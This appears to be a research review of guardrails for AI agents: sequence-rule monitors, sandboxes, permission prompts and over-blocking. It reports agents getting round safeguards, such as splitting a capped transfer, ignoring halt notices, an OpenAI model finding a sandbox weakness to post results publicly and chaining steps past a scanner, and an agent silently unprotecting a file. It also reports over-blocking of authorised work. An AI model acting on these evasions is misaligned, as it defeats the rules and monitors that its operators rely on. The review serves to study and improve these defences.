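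Withholding the reason a step failed can also encourage workarounds. When a step fails, KAIJU has a model propose a replacement, which may use different arguments or another tool. Because the model's input doesn't show that the gate blocked the step, the model may propose another way to do what the rules were meant to prevent. As with Agent-C's repeated attempts, the gate stops such a replacement only if the rules cover it.

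## Agents that work around rules without an attacker

Agents sometimes look for a way around a rule without being asked, as KAIJU's might. Experiments can measure how often this happens, but only for the models and tasks tested. Companies' incident reports describe real work, but they seldom say how many similar runs went smoothly, so they usually can't be used to calculate a rate.

### A transfer cap with a ban on splitting

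In Wu and colleagues' payment test, the prompt suggested splitting the sum. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) tested what agents do when their instructions forbid splitting. The agent worked in a simulated bank with a limit of $1,000 per transfer. The written policy banned splitting a payment to avoid the limit and required the agent to respect the purpose of the rule as well as its wording.

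The 250 prompts were ordinary requests, and none told the agent to evade the rules. Some were plain. Others described the transfer as an internal adjustment, required some arithmetic first, claimed an administrator's authority, or described an emergency. Each prompt ran in three modes: text only, a transfer tool with violations recorded but allowed, and a transfer tool with violations blocked. With two models, this made 1,500 runs. The table gives the share of runs with tools in which the model broke the policy or tried to:

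| Kind of request | Llama 3.1 70B | Mistral 7B |
|---|---|---|
| Plain | 63% | 0% |
| Internal adjustment | 85% | 76% |
| Arithmetic first | 82% | 57% |
| Claimed authority | 44% | 26% |
| Emergency | 12% | 18% |

In text-only mode, Llama never proposed a violation. Mistral broke the policy in 2% of its answers to the authority prompts, 18% for the arithmetic prompts and 18% for the emergency prompts, the last of which matches its rate with tools. Mistral's text-only results contradict the paper's abstract, which reports perfect compliance for both models in this mode.

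In the case that Yu and colleagues describe in detail, the model was asked to move $2,000 as an internal correction. When it answered in text, it refused and cited the limit. When it had the tool and nothing was blocked, it announced two separate transfers and sent $1,000 twice. When blocking was on, it tried to send the full $2,000 and the simulation stopped it. The office firm's transfer rule would have allowed both $1,000 payments.

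The simulation hadn't denied anything in that mode, so the split wasn't a reaction to a denial. It is also unclear why the model's first call differed between the two modes with tools, since Yu and colleagues gave it the same text in both and had switched off the usual randomness in its choices.

The 85% counts direct attempts to exceed the limit, which a per-call rule blocks, as well as split payments. Yu and colleagues mention "several instances" of splitting but don't count them, so their experiment shows that an agent can split a payment despite an explicit ban, but not how often.

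They also argue that blocking hides how often agents try to break rules. On the arithmetic prompts, they report that Llama attempted a violation in 82% of cases but completed one in only 41%. This gap may come from how they counted, because the sample was 100 runs and blocking was on in half of them. If Llama tried to break the policy in 41 of the 50 runs in each mode, it made 82 attempts in 100 runs and completed only the 41 that weren't blocked. Their advice to record attempts as well as outcomes is still sensible, because a firm that logs only completed payments wouldn't know if its agent proposed a forbidden one every day.

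Both models are well behind current ones, and the study covers a single kind of task. Yu and colleagues wrote the prompts as stress tests and expect lower rates in routine use. The large differences between the rows also suggest that a change of wording could alter the figures substantially.

### Notices that ask an agent to keep out

In *Will the Agent Recuse, and Will It Stop?*, Munirathinam (2026) tested a notice that no monitor enforced. A server displayed a message that prohibited automated access and asked any AI agent to disconnect and report the notice to its operator. The agent had to check how much disk space was free, and its login worked, so the notice was the only obstacle.

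Without the notice, the agents completed the task in 98 of 100 runs. With it, four of the five models withdrew in a combined 66 of 80 runs. The fifth, Llama 3.3 70B, mostly failed to connect properly. It registered the notice in three of its 20 runs and ignored it each time.

Munirathinam also tested whether agents stop partway through a task. The agent was running a health check on the server, and after its first or second command it received a message that the operation had been halted and that it should issue no more commands. The results for the four models that reliably registered the first notice were:

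| Model | Withdrew at the notice | Stopped when told to halt |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini | 20 of 20 | 0 of 40 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 | 20 of 20 | Not tested |
| GPT-4o | 15 of 20 | 0 of 20 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 11 of 20 | 16 of 20 |

GPT-4o mini always obeyed the notice at the start but never obeyed the halt. Gemini obeyed the notice least often of the four models, but it was the only one that stopped midway. An operator therefore can't assume that a model that obeys a notice at the start will also stop when told to midway.

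Where the halt message appeared affected whether the two OpenAI models noticed it, but not whether they obeyed it. They never mentioned it when it came at the end of a command's output. When it came as a message in the conversation, they always acknowledged it but still finished the health check, usually with two or three more commands.

An agent is sometimes right to ignore such a message. Munirathinam acknowledges that a malicious server could use a notice to manipulate an agent, for example to stop it from doing harmless work. A model that has learned to distrust instructions in tool results might therefore ignore a genuine halt, though this wouldn't explain why the OpenAI models also ignored the halt in the conversation.

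Obedience can also cause over-blocking. In a smaller test, the agent's instructions stated that the server's owner had authorised the disk check. GPT-4o then went ahead in four of five runs, but GPT-4o mini still withdrew in all five. If the owner really had given permission, those five withdrawals stopped legitimate work.

Showing agents a notice to slow down had no measurable effect. This is weak evidence about rate limits, because the disk check often took only one command, so the agent had nothing to slow down.

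Munirathinam then added a program that ended the agent's loop as soon as the halt appeared. It stopped all 120 runs across six models. Without it, agents on the same task stopped by themselves in only 28 of 120 runs, and 20 of those were Gemini's. As Munirathinam points out, the program stops every run by design, so the test mainly confirms that it worked with all six models. The agents that carried on without the program didn't need a workaround, because they could ignore the request. These results are a good reason not to rely on a notice in place of a monitor, but they don't show what an agent does after a monitor has denied a call.

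### Recovery from a fault and evasion of a rule

Developers usually want an agent to find another way when a tool fails. *PlanBench-XL* (Liu, Lin and colleagues, 2026) measures this ability with 327 tasks in a simulated retail business. The agent has 1,665 tools but must search for them by description, and each task needs at least five different calls.

In some runs, the benchmark replaces tools that the agent needs with one of three substitutes:

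- a tool that returns an error message
- a tool that silently returns a useless or wrong value
- a tool with a similar description that does something else

At least one path to the answer always stays open. GPT-5.4 solved 51.90% of the tasks with nothing blocked, about 30% when only one path remained, and 11.36% when the one remaining path was the longest. Silent failures reduced success more than error messages did, partly because agents used the wrong values in later calls. Liu and colleagues also tried telling agents to keep exploring after a wrong answer, which raised most models' scores by less than five percentage points.

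PlanBench-XL contains no rules, so it doesn't measure evasion, but it tests a skill that an agent also needs to get around a rule. When a call fails or is denied, the agent looks for other calls that achieve the same goal. Suppose the office firm's mail server is down and a supplier needs the price list. The agent could help by saving the list to the shared folder and publishing the folder. But if the monitor had denied an email containing customer figures, the same two steps would be a permitted way to share the figures, which the firm wanted to prevent. Claude Opus 4.5's upgrade of the basic economy ticket can likewise be seen as a helpful solution or as evasion.

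The results suggest that a rule may hold against many agents with no attacker behind them if every permitted route around it is long. But this protection depends on agents planning poorly, which developers are trying to correct. Liu and colleagues propose using their environment to train agents as well as test them. An agent trained there would learn to look for another path after every block, because none of the blocks means that an action is forbidden. The office agent also has a much easier search than the agents in PlanBench-XL. It has five tools, all visible, and the route through the shared folder takes two calls after the read.

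Anthropic describes the same tradeoff in its own models. Its more capable models misread situations less often, but they are also better at reaching a goal in ways that no written restriction covers.

A benchmark can also score an agent as correct for stopping when it is blocked. *Probing agent overeagerness in realistic settings with continuation audits* (2026) examines programming agents that go beyond what the user allowed. In one example, the agent's instructions listed certain files as protected. The agent removed the protection from one of them, edited it, carried on with five more files and never told the user. In another, the agent found that it couldn't write to a protected file, reported this and left the decision to the developer. The audit treats that report as the right result, whereas PlanBench-XL would give a score of zero to an agent that stopped at the same point.

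Firms therefore need to know how an agent behaves on both kinds of test, because a high score for recovery does not show whether the agent distinguishes a broken tool from a forbidden one.

### Telling the agent the rules

Anthropic's Siren test, published in November 2026, measured how much it helps to state the rules in the agent's instructions. According to ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Tests Whether AI Agents Can Be Tempted To Go Rogue* (2026), the test gave Claude models routine tasks in 26 deliberately weakened sandboxes and placed something useful for the task just outside. Across more than 1,700 scenarios, recent models looked outside the sandbox, or reached or tried to reach something there, 21% to 32% of the time. According to Infobae's *Anthropic puso trampas a sus agentes de IA para ver si escapan* (2026), some tasks were impossible to finish from inside the sandbox. The prompts added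 urgency or stressed the stakes but never gave permission to leave.

Anthropic separately counted the cases in which a model used what it found in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. Most of these excursions did not lead to such use. It occurred in 0.6% to 1.6% of scenarios for the four newest models, compared with 12.7% for Claude Mythos 5.1 and 25.8% for Claude Mythos 5.

Anthropic then added a description of the sandbox and six rules to the instructions. One rule required the agent to stop and report if the task needed access it didn't have. After this change, the models crossed the boundary 68% to 96% less often, according to Clubic's *Anthropic a tendu 1 700 pièges à Claude pour voir s'il s'échappe*. The newest models still crossed it in about 2% of scenarios or fewer, and Mythos 5 in nearly a quarter. A separate tool for reporting weaknesses in the sandbox lowered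 the rate by 7 to 33 percentage points. Giving the agent a permitted way to respond to a block seems to reduce workarounds, though the effect varied widely between models.

Anthropic doesn't present these figures as estimates of what happens in real use. The models often suspected they were being tested, and Claude Sonnet 5.5 raised the possibility in its reasoning in 67% of scenarios. Anthropic can't tell whether that suspicion made the models more careful, and it can only partly explain why the newer models did better than the older ones.

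An instruction to stop and report doesn't always work, either. In one run in *The Agent Knew* (2026), the agent had instructions to stop and explain if it couldn't finish the task within its constraints. When it was denied an edit to a locked file, the model, Muse Glimmer, worked around the denial without asking again. It disclosed both the denial and the workaround in its report, but only after the edit.

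Siren measures the restraint of models that Anthropic has trained not to cross such boundaries. By contrast, the security lab Irregular used a low-safeguard setting and found that four models reached restricted data in 107 of 120 runs despite a deterministic check on text, according to Help Net Security's *AI agents shrugged off stop warnings and grabbed restricted data*.

### OpenAI's long-running model

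The clearest report from a company's own work is OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (20 July 2026). It describes a model trained to work alone for very long periods, which a limited group inside the company was using. Earlier models usually stopped and returned to the user when they met a restriction in their sandbox, but this one often kept trying and sometimes looked for ways to act outside the sandbox.

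In one internal test at OpenAI, the user told the model to post its results only to the company's chat system. The model instead followed the instructions of the public benchmark it was working on, which asked for results on a public website. It spent about an hour finding a weakness in the sandbox, then published the results. Earlier models had given up on that part of the task. OpenAI soon withdrew the post, but other participants had already read it and used the method in their own entries.

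In another case, the model tried to recover other systems' private solutions to its problem. A scanner blocked its first attempt, and it then found a series of steps that got past the scanner. OpenAI observes that each step could look acceptable on its own while the sequence led to an outcome that nobody would have approved. The model said, both to the user and in its reasoning, that it was trying to get around the scanner. A monitor that checks only tool calls would have missed those statements.

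OpenAI paused access to the model, built new tests from the incidents, and trained the model to remember instructions better during long runs. It also added a monitor that reviews the whole trajectory (the run so far) for signs that the model is bypassing a user's constraint or a safety boundary. The monitor can pause the session and alert the user, who can let the work continue if the alarm was false. OpenAI then restored limited access.

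Before doing so, it replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved, with the new safeguards in place. The safeguards caught "considerably more" of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged every action they missed to be of low severity. This replay ran the model again, so the model could respond when the monitor intervened, whereas the replay by Kekatos and colleagues checked fixed recordings. But OpenAI warns in a footnote that randomness and imperfect reconstruction of the environments could lead the model to act differently than it had originally, so some of the improvement may be chance.

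OpenAI gives no numbers for the replay, and it assigned the severity ratings itself. In one of the missed actions, the model tried without a good reason to get into other employees' machines. The attempt failed, but another company might not call it minor. In another, the model issued a command that would have ended every process it had permission to end on a machine if the command had not timed out.

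Several weeks after restoring access, OpenAI had observed no serious circumvention. It doesn't report how often the monitor interrupted harmless work. It calls the first version deliberately conservative and says it has since tuned the monitor to reduce unnecessary interruptions, which suggests over-blocking was noticeable.

The trajectory monitor checks for signs of evasion that nobody has described in advance, which fixed sequence rules cannot do. Unlike a fixed rule, however, it can return different verdicts on the same trace.

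An agent restricted to approved services can still work around the restriction. In the July 2026 break-in at the AI company Hugging Face, OpenAI's agents reached the internet mainly by exploiting previously unknown flaws in an internal package service they had permission to use, according to OpenAI's technical report. When a firm adds a service to an allowlist, it approves everything the agent can make that service do, which may be more than the firm or the service's developer intended.

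## Legitimate work that the rules did not foresee

A rule may deny legitimate work that its author did not foresee. The general approval rules flagged 29.3% of harmless recorded runs, and policy checks kept FIDES and CaMeL from completing a large share of their ordinary tasks. Only live tests can show whether an agent finds another plan when a rule denies one.

### One task, many plans

Suppose the office firm is holding a dinner for its customers, and the manager asks the agent to tell the caterer how many guests to expect. The agent reads the replies in the customer records, counts 34 acceptances and proposes an email that says "34 guests on Thursday". The monitor denies it because the rule forbids external email after a read. The rule is sensible, but here it blocks a correct plan that would have told the caterer nothing about any individual customer.

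If the manager asks the agent to look up a customer's last order and email the caterer to confirm Thursday's delivery time, the agent can do both only by sending the email first. A list of approved sequences would have to include these two tasks in either order, along with every other reasonable way to do the job.

Zhou and Zhang describe the agent's problem in terms of sets. Let Π be the plans that would do a task well enough, *A*(π) the permissions that plan π needs, and *G* the permissions the agent currently has. The agent must find a plan

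π ∈ Π such that *A*(π) ⊆ *G*.

If the rules block every plan that would complete the task, the task can get done only if the rules change or a person steps in. If the rules allow such a plan, the agent may still fail to find it, in which case a better agent or a clearer error message might be enough.

*G* can also change while the agent works. Zhou and Zhang point out that an agent often discovers what it needs only after it has some intermediate results, and that someone may withdraw an approval while a message is waiting to go out. For example, the caterer might write back to ask about allergies, and the manager might agree to share them. A rule written in January does not account for that agreement. Zhou and Zhang suggest granting permissions in stages. The agent would first get limited permission to explore, then separately request any extra access its chosen plan requires.

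### Tasks that a policy makes impossible

Davidovich, Amar and colleagues (2026), in *Permission Denied*, measured the two kinds of failure separately. They tested 12 models on Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of 89 tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. Each model attempted each task three times under each of three policies:

- **Control.** The agent has administrator rights, an open internet connection and a writable disk.
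- **Non-root.** The agent loses its administrator rights.
- **NIST-derived high.** The agent also loses write access to most of the disk and can reach only about 200 approved internet domains. The policy draws on security controls published by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST).

The operating system enforces the limits and nobody tells the agent about them, so a forbidden action looks like an ordinary error.

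To find out which tasks remained possible under the strictest policy, the researchers first replayed the benchmark's reference solutions, and 50 still worked. For another 32 tasks, they wrote new solutions that complied with the policy. The remaining seven tasks (7.9%) require an action that the policy forbids, so no agent could complete them.

The table gives the share of runs with each outcome on the 82 possible tasks:

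| Outcome | Control | Non-root | NIST-derived high |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | 72.5% | 66.9% | 65.1% |
| Ran out of time | 12.0% | 14.5% | 16.4% |
| Wrong solution | 12.8% | 15.5% | 15.5% |
| Stopped early | 2.4% | 2.6% | 2.7% |

The strictest policy thus lowered scores by 7.4 percentage points even on tasks that agents could still complete. The drop was larger across all 89 tasks: Grok 4.5 lost 7.1 points on the full set but 2.4 on the possible tasks, and Claude Sonnet 5 lost 18.3 on the full set and 13.5 on the possible tasks. The full-set figures include failures on tasks that the policy had ruled out, which are not the agents' fault.

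Most of the remaining loss came from the 32 tasks whose usual solution no longer worked. Success on those fell from 70.3% to 54.5%. On the other 50, it fell from 73.8% to 71.8%, a drop that Davidovich and colleagues consider indistinguishable from noise. This suggests that a firm can test a new rule with little effort by replaying some known good solutions under it before running any agent. Agents are likely to struggle on the tasks whose solutions break.

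The internet restrictions also show that there can be many ways to do a task. The reference solutions used 30 domains, 21 of which were not on the approved list, but this alone made only one task impossible. In every other case, the agent could get an equivalent file from an approved site.

Finding these alternatives was expensive. The researchers ran GPT-5.6 Luna 100 times under the strictest policy on each of two tasks, and the median cost of a run roughly tripled on both. The agent almost always built a workaround, such as compiling a tool from its source code or finding substitute data. These workarounds were legitimate, since the policy allowed them and the user wanted the result. The agent's success rate stayed the same on one task but fell from 90% to 29% on the other.

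The benchmark's graders also did not allow for some valid plans. In one task, agents built the required tool in a folder they could write to, but the automatic check looked for it elsewhere. When the researchers changed the check to accept the agents' folder, the success rate under the strictest policy rose from 0% to 80.6%.

These policies restrict each action regardless of what came before, so the figures don't measure how sequence rules affect the amount of work completed. Davidovich and colleagues also didn't test how well the policies stop attacks. A firm can learn from the study how much less work agents complete under such restrictions, but not whether the added security is worth the loss.

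### What looser matching would have allowed

Some over-blocking might come from trivial differences in text. If a rule specifies "London" and the agent writes "london", a monitor that compares the text exactly will deny a correct call. If most wrongful denials were like this, looser matching would fix them.

Liu (2026), in *From Tool Connection to Execution Control*, tested this idea on AgentDojo tasks with live models. The rules for each task came from the benchmark's reference solution. The agent could use every reading tool, but it could change something only with a tool that the solution used, and with the same values in the fields that the rule checked, such as the recipient or date. Two monitors with different designs enforced these rules and denied 241 writes in total. Liu then compared each denied write with the reference solution:

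| Result of the comparison | Denied writes |
|---|---|
| Different in substance | 219 |
| Used a tool that the reference solution didn't use | 15 |
| Unresolved | 6 |
| Same effect as the reference solution | 1 |

Matching formats, cities and identities more loosely, including ignoring differences in capitalization and stray spaces, would not have allowed any of the 241. In a replay that allowed all 241, four attacks succeeded that the monitors had stopped.

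However, few of the denials stopped an attack. In the first study, 10 of the 50 denied writes served an attacker's goal. A follow-up added 191 denials, but no model attempted an attack in it. About 230 denials therefore blocked the agent's own attempts to do the user's task. Of the 40 such denials in the first study, 15 concerned a date or time, 10 a channel name, 8 a title, 5 a city with its postal code, and 2 a tool that the reference solution didn't use.

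The comparison doesn't show how many of these denials were over-blocking, because a reference solution is only one correct way to do a task. Suppose the user asks for a lunch with a colleague next week, and the reference solution creates an event called "Lunch" at noon. An event called "Lunch with Sarah" at 12:30 differs in substance but might suit the user just as well. An event on the wrong day would also differ, but the monitor would be right to stop it. Liu accepts that a mismatch alone proves neither an attack nor a legitimate alternative.

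The completion rates are more informative. In the follow-up, agents without planted text completed the user's task in 68 of 69 sessions with no monitor, 60 of 68 with one monitor and 59 of 67 with the other. Completion fell by about ten percentage points under rules written by someone who already had a correct answer. A real firm has no reference solution when the agent starts, so it must write its rules with less information. It could make them more permissive, which would block less work but leave more room for harm.

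Liu also tested a sequence rule much like the office firm's email rule, using real tool servers and scripted calls. Once a client had read a secret, the rule blocked it from sending anything outside. This stopped the secret from leaking, but it also blocked an unrelated note and a legitimate copy of the secret to a permitted private file. Ordinary per-call permissions allowed all three. A design that gave the client a reference to the secret instead of its text, much like FIDES's variables, blocked the leak and allowed the other two, though it couldn't stop a client that already had the text. Because Liu scripted the calls, the test shows which calls each design blocks but not how often an agent would attempt them.

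### Blocking what cannot be undone

A firm that can't list every good plan could try to block actions that can't be reversed. Kang, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *POLAR*, built a monitor on this principle. A person first records, for each tool that changes something, whether another tool can undo it and at what loss. The monitor then looks for a sequence of steps π that would reverse the proposed call, and scores each step *u* from 0 to 1. The whole sequence gets the score of its weakest step,

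φ(π) = min φ(*u*) for *u* in π,

and the monitor blocks the call if this is below 0.80 or if it finds no complete way back. An outgoing message scores zero because nobody can unsend it. With these settings, the monitor would block every external email from the office agent, including the one with the guest count.

Kang and colleagues tested POLAR with six models on τ²-bench. The monitor blocked 1,745 calls, of which 662 were in retail tasks, 569 in airline and 514 in telecom. In retail, it most often blocked returns, exchanges and cancellations, which are ordinary reasons to contact a shop.

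The average task score rose in only 8 of the 18 combinations of model and domain. Four of the six models scored 0.11 to 0.18 higher on the airline tasks, on a scale from 0 to 1. In retail, five of the six did worse, and GPT-OSS-120B's score fell from 0.455 to 0.213.

Kang and colleagues don't claim a rate of wrongful blocks or an amount of prevented harm, because nobody labelled the blocked calls as harmful or authorised. They also built versions that ask the user or only log the call, but their surviving records of those two are unreliable, so they don't rank the three versions.

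The airline gains may not come from judging reversibility. A version that blocked almost every change raised the score of one small model by 0.087, compared with 0.080 for the full version. In some airline tasks the agent should refuse the customer's request, so an agent that can't change anything presumably passes those by default.

### Who writes the rules

POLAR's results depend partly on how a person described each tool. Rules written by hand are easy to inspect, but a small mistake can have a large effect. One of AWS's Dogwood examples imposes a one-minute pause between transfers. Confusing requests with responses in that rule would turn the pause into a permanent ban.

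Even a correctly written rule can wrongly deny an action because of timing. AWS records a tool's response shortly after the call finishes. If a rule allows a transfer only after a lookup, and the agent proposes the transfer the moment the lookup returns, AWS may not have recorded the response yet. The monitor can then deny the transfer even though the agent followed the required order. AWS advises waiting for the record before making the next call.

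AWS also lets customers describe a rule in plain language instead of writing the Dogwood code, but its guide gives no error rate for the translation. A translation can go wrong even when the original rule is correct. In an example from Zhou and Zhang, a user allows an agent to send one summary to Alice, and the written policy permits exactly that. But the system issues a credential that permits sending mail to anyone. The mail server checks the credential correctly, and the agent can write to Bob.

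Zhou and Zhang consider a translation faithful only if the system allows only effects that the policy permits. This rules out the email to Bob, but a system could meet the condition and still block work the policy permits, so a firm has to check for that too.

Other systems write rules for the task at hand. According to Zhou and Zhang's survey, Conseca derives a policy from context that the operator has marked as trusted, while DRIFT predicts a sequence of calls and limits on their arguments, which it can revise during the run. Such a system could permit the office agent to send a single email to the caterer. An attacker might influence a revision, so Progent requires approval before a policy can expand. The survey compares how these systems work but gives no error rates for the rules they produce.

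Anthropic has published error rates for a related method, in which a model applies plain-language rules directly. In Claude Code's auto mode, a second model reads the user's messages and the agent's tool calls. It blocks risky calls according to more than 20 written rules, such as a ban on sending internal data outside. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* gives these results:

| Version | Harmless calls blocked | Overeager actions missed |
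|---|---|---|
| Fast first check only | 8.5% | 6.6% |
| First check, then careful reasoning about anything flagged | 0.4% | 17% |

The first column comes from 10,000 calls by Anthropic's own staff. The second comes from only 52 real cases in which an agent had gone beyond what the user authorised. In most of the misses that Anthropic examined, the model identified the action as dangerous but wrongly classified it as authorised by the user. For example, it might treat "clean up the PR" (a proposed set of code changes) as permission to overwrite shared history.

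At a rate of 0.4% per call, a session of 100 calls would have a 1 − 0.996¹⁰⁰ ≈ 33% chance of at least one wrongful denial, if the risk were independent for each call. Anthropic limits the damage by telling the agent why it was denied and letting it try a safer approach. After three denials in a row or 20 in a session, Claude Code escalates to a person.

The rate also depends on the requests. BestHub's *Can Claude Code's Auto Mode Replace Human Review?* describes a stress test with 128 prompts of varying specificity and risk, for jobs such as cancelling a process or cleaning up old files. Auto mode blocked 19.8% of the harmless actions and allowed 81.0% of the dangerous ones. The test deliberately used borderline cases, so it doesn't contradict the 0.4% for everyday work. But a firm whose staff give vague instructions about risky systems should expect worse results than Anthropic's.

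### When the rule asks a person

Asking a person for approval can let through legitimate work that no rule foresaw. The manager could approve the caterer's email with one click. But the protection then depends on whether she reads the request, and people approve nearly everything. Anthropic first reported that Claude Code users approved about 93% of permission prompts and paid less attention as they received more of them. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) gives the figure as 97%.

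Most of the requests are probably safe, so a high approval rate doesn't prove that people are careless. Better evidence comes from an experiment with 1,053 paid testers, which replaced one prompt partway through a coding session with a clearly dangerous command that would not run. Only 143 testers (13.6%) rejected it. The rejection rate was about 17% early in a session and about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Auto mode blocked 89% of the same commands.

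The testers weren't working on their own projects, so they had less to lose than real users and may have been less careful. Anthropic also has an interest in the result, because it sells the product that performed better. The comparison covers only dangerous commands, so it doesn't show whether people or the model would have refused harmless commands more often.

Claude Code's users reject 39% of the plans it presents for approval, compared with 3% of individual permission requests. Some of those rejections must be disagreements about the approach that have nothing to do with safety. Still, users seem to think more carefully about a request to approve a whole plan than about another request to approve a single command.

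Zhou and Zhang similarly propose that agents group related operations into one clearly limited request and reuse an approval while its conditions still hold. The manager could approve "send the guest count to the caterer". That approval would also cover sending a corrected count the next day, but not sending the guest list.

Limiting what the agent can reach also reduces the number of questions, because fewer of its actions need approval. Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) reports that sandboxing cut permission prompts by 84% in the company's internal use. But these limits also block some legitimate work. Anthropic acknowledges that each new capability needs configuring and that tasks requiring network access don't fit inside the sandbox. Many agents in *Permission Denied* also ran into trouble with such tasks.

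### Pressure to widen the rules

Users who tire of approving requests often loosen the rules. According to Anthropic, by June 2026, 49.5% of active users of Claude Code's command-line version had written a rule that lets the agent run shell commands without asking. About 5% allowed any command. Another 43% allowed programs such as Python, which can run arbitrary code, so their rules permit nearly as much. The share of users with such rules was growing by roughly five percentage points every five weeks.

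Many users go further and turn off permission prompts. A quarter of interactive sessions start in a mode that bypasses permission checks, and 62% of users have either used that mode or clicked "don't ask again" for shell commands. The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else* reports that in another Anthropic study, new users approved everything automatically in about 20% of sessions and gave the agent more autonomy as they gained experience.

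Blocking too much can therefore weaken protection as well as stop useful work. Suppose the office firm's monitor blocks emails to the caterer, a customer and the auditor in the same week. If the manager responds by allowing all external email, the agent can leak the customer list by emailing it directly, without using the shared folder. A narrower rule would protect the customers better if the firm kept it in place.

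Auto mode counters this by ignoring a user's broadest permissions while it runs, because they would let commands skip the second model. The software company Gusto adopted auto mode because frequent prompts were pushing its engineers towards bypassing the checks. About 10% of Gusto's sessions since then have included a denial. Anthropic presents this as evidence that auto mode has a real effect without slowing legitimate tasks, but the figure doesn't show how many of the denied actions were dangerous. Someone would have to label the denials to find out, and the same is true of POLAR's 1,745 blocked calls.
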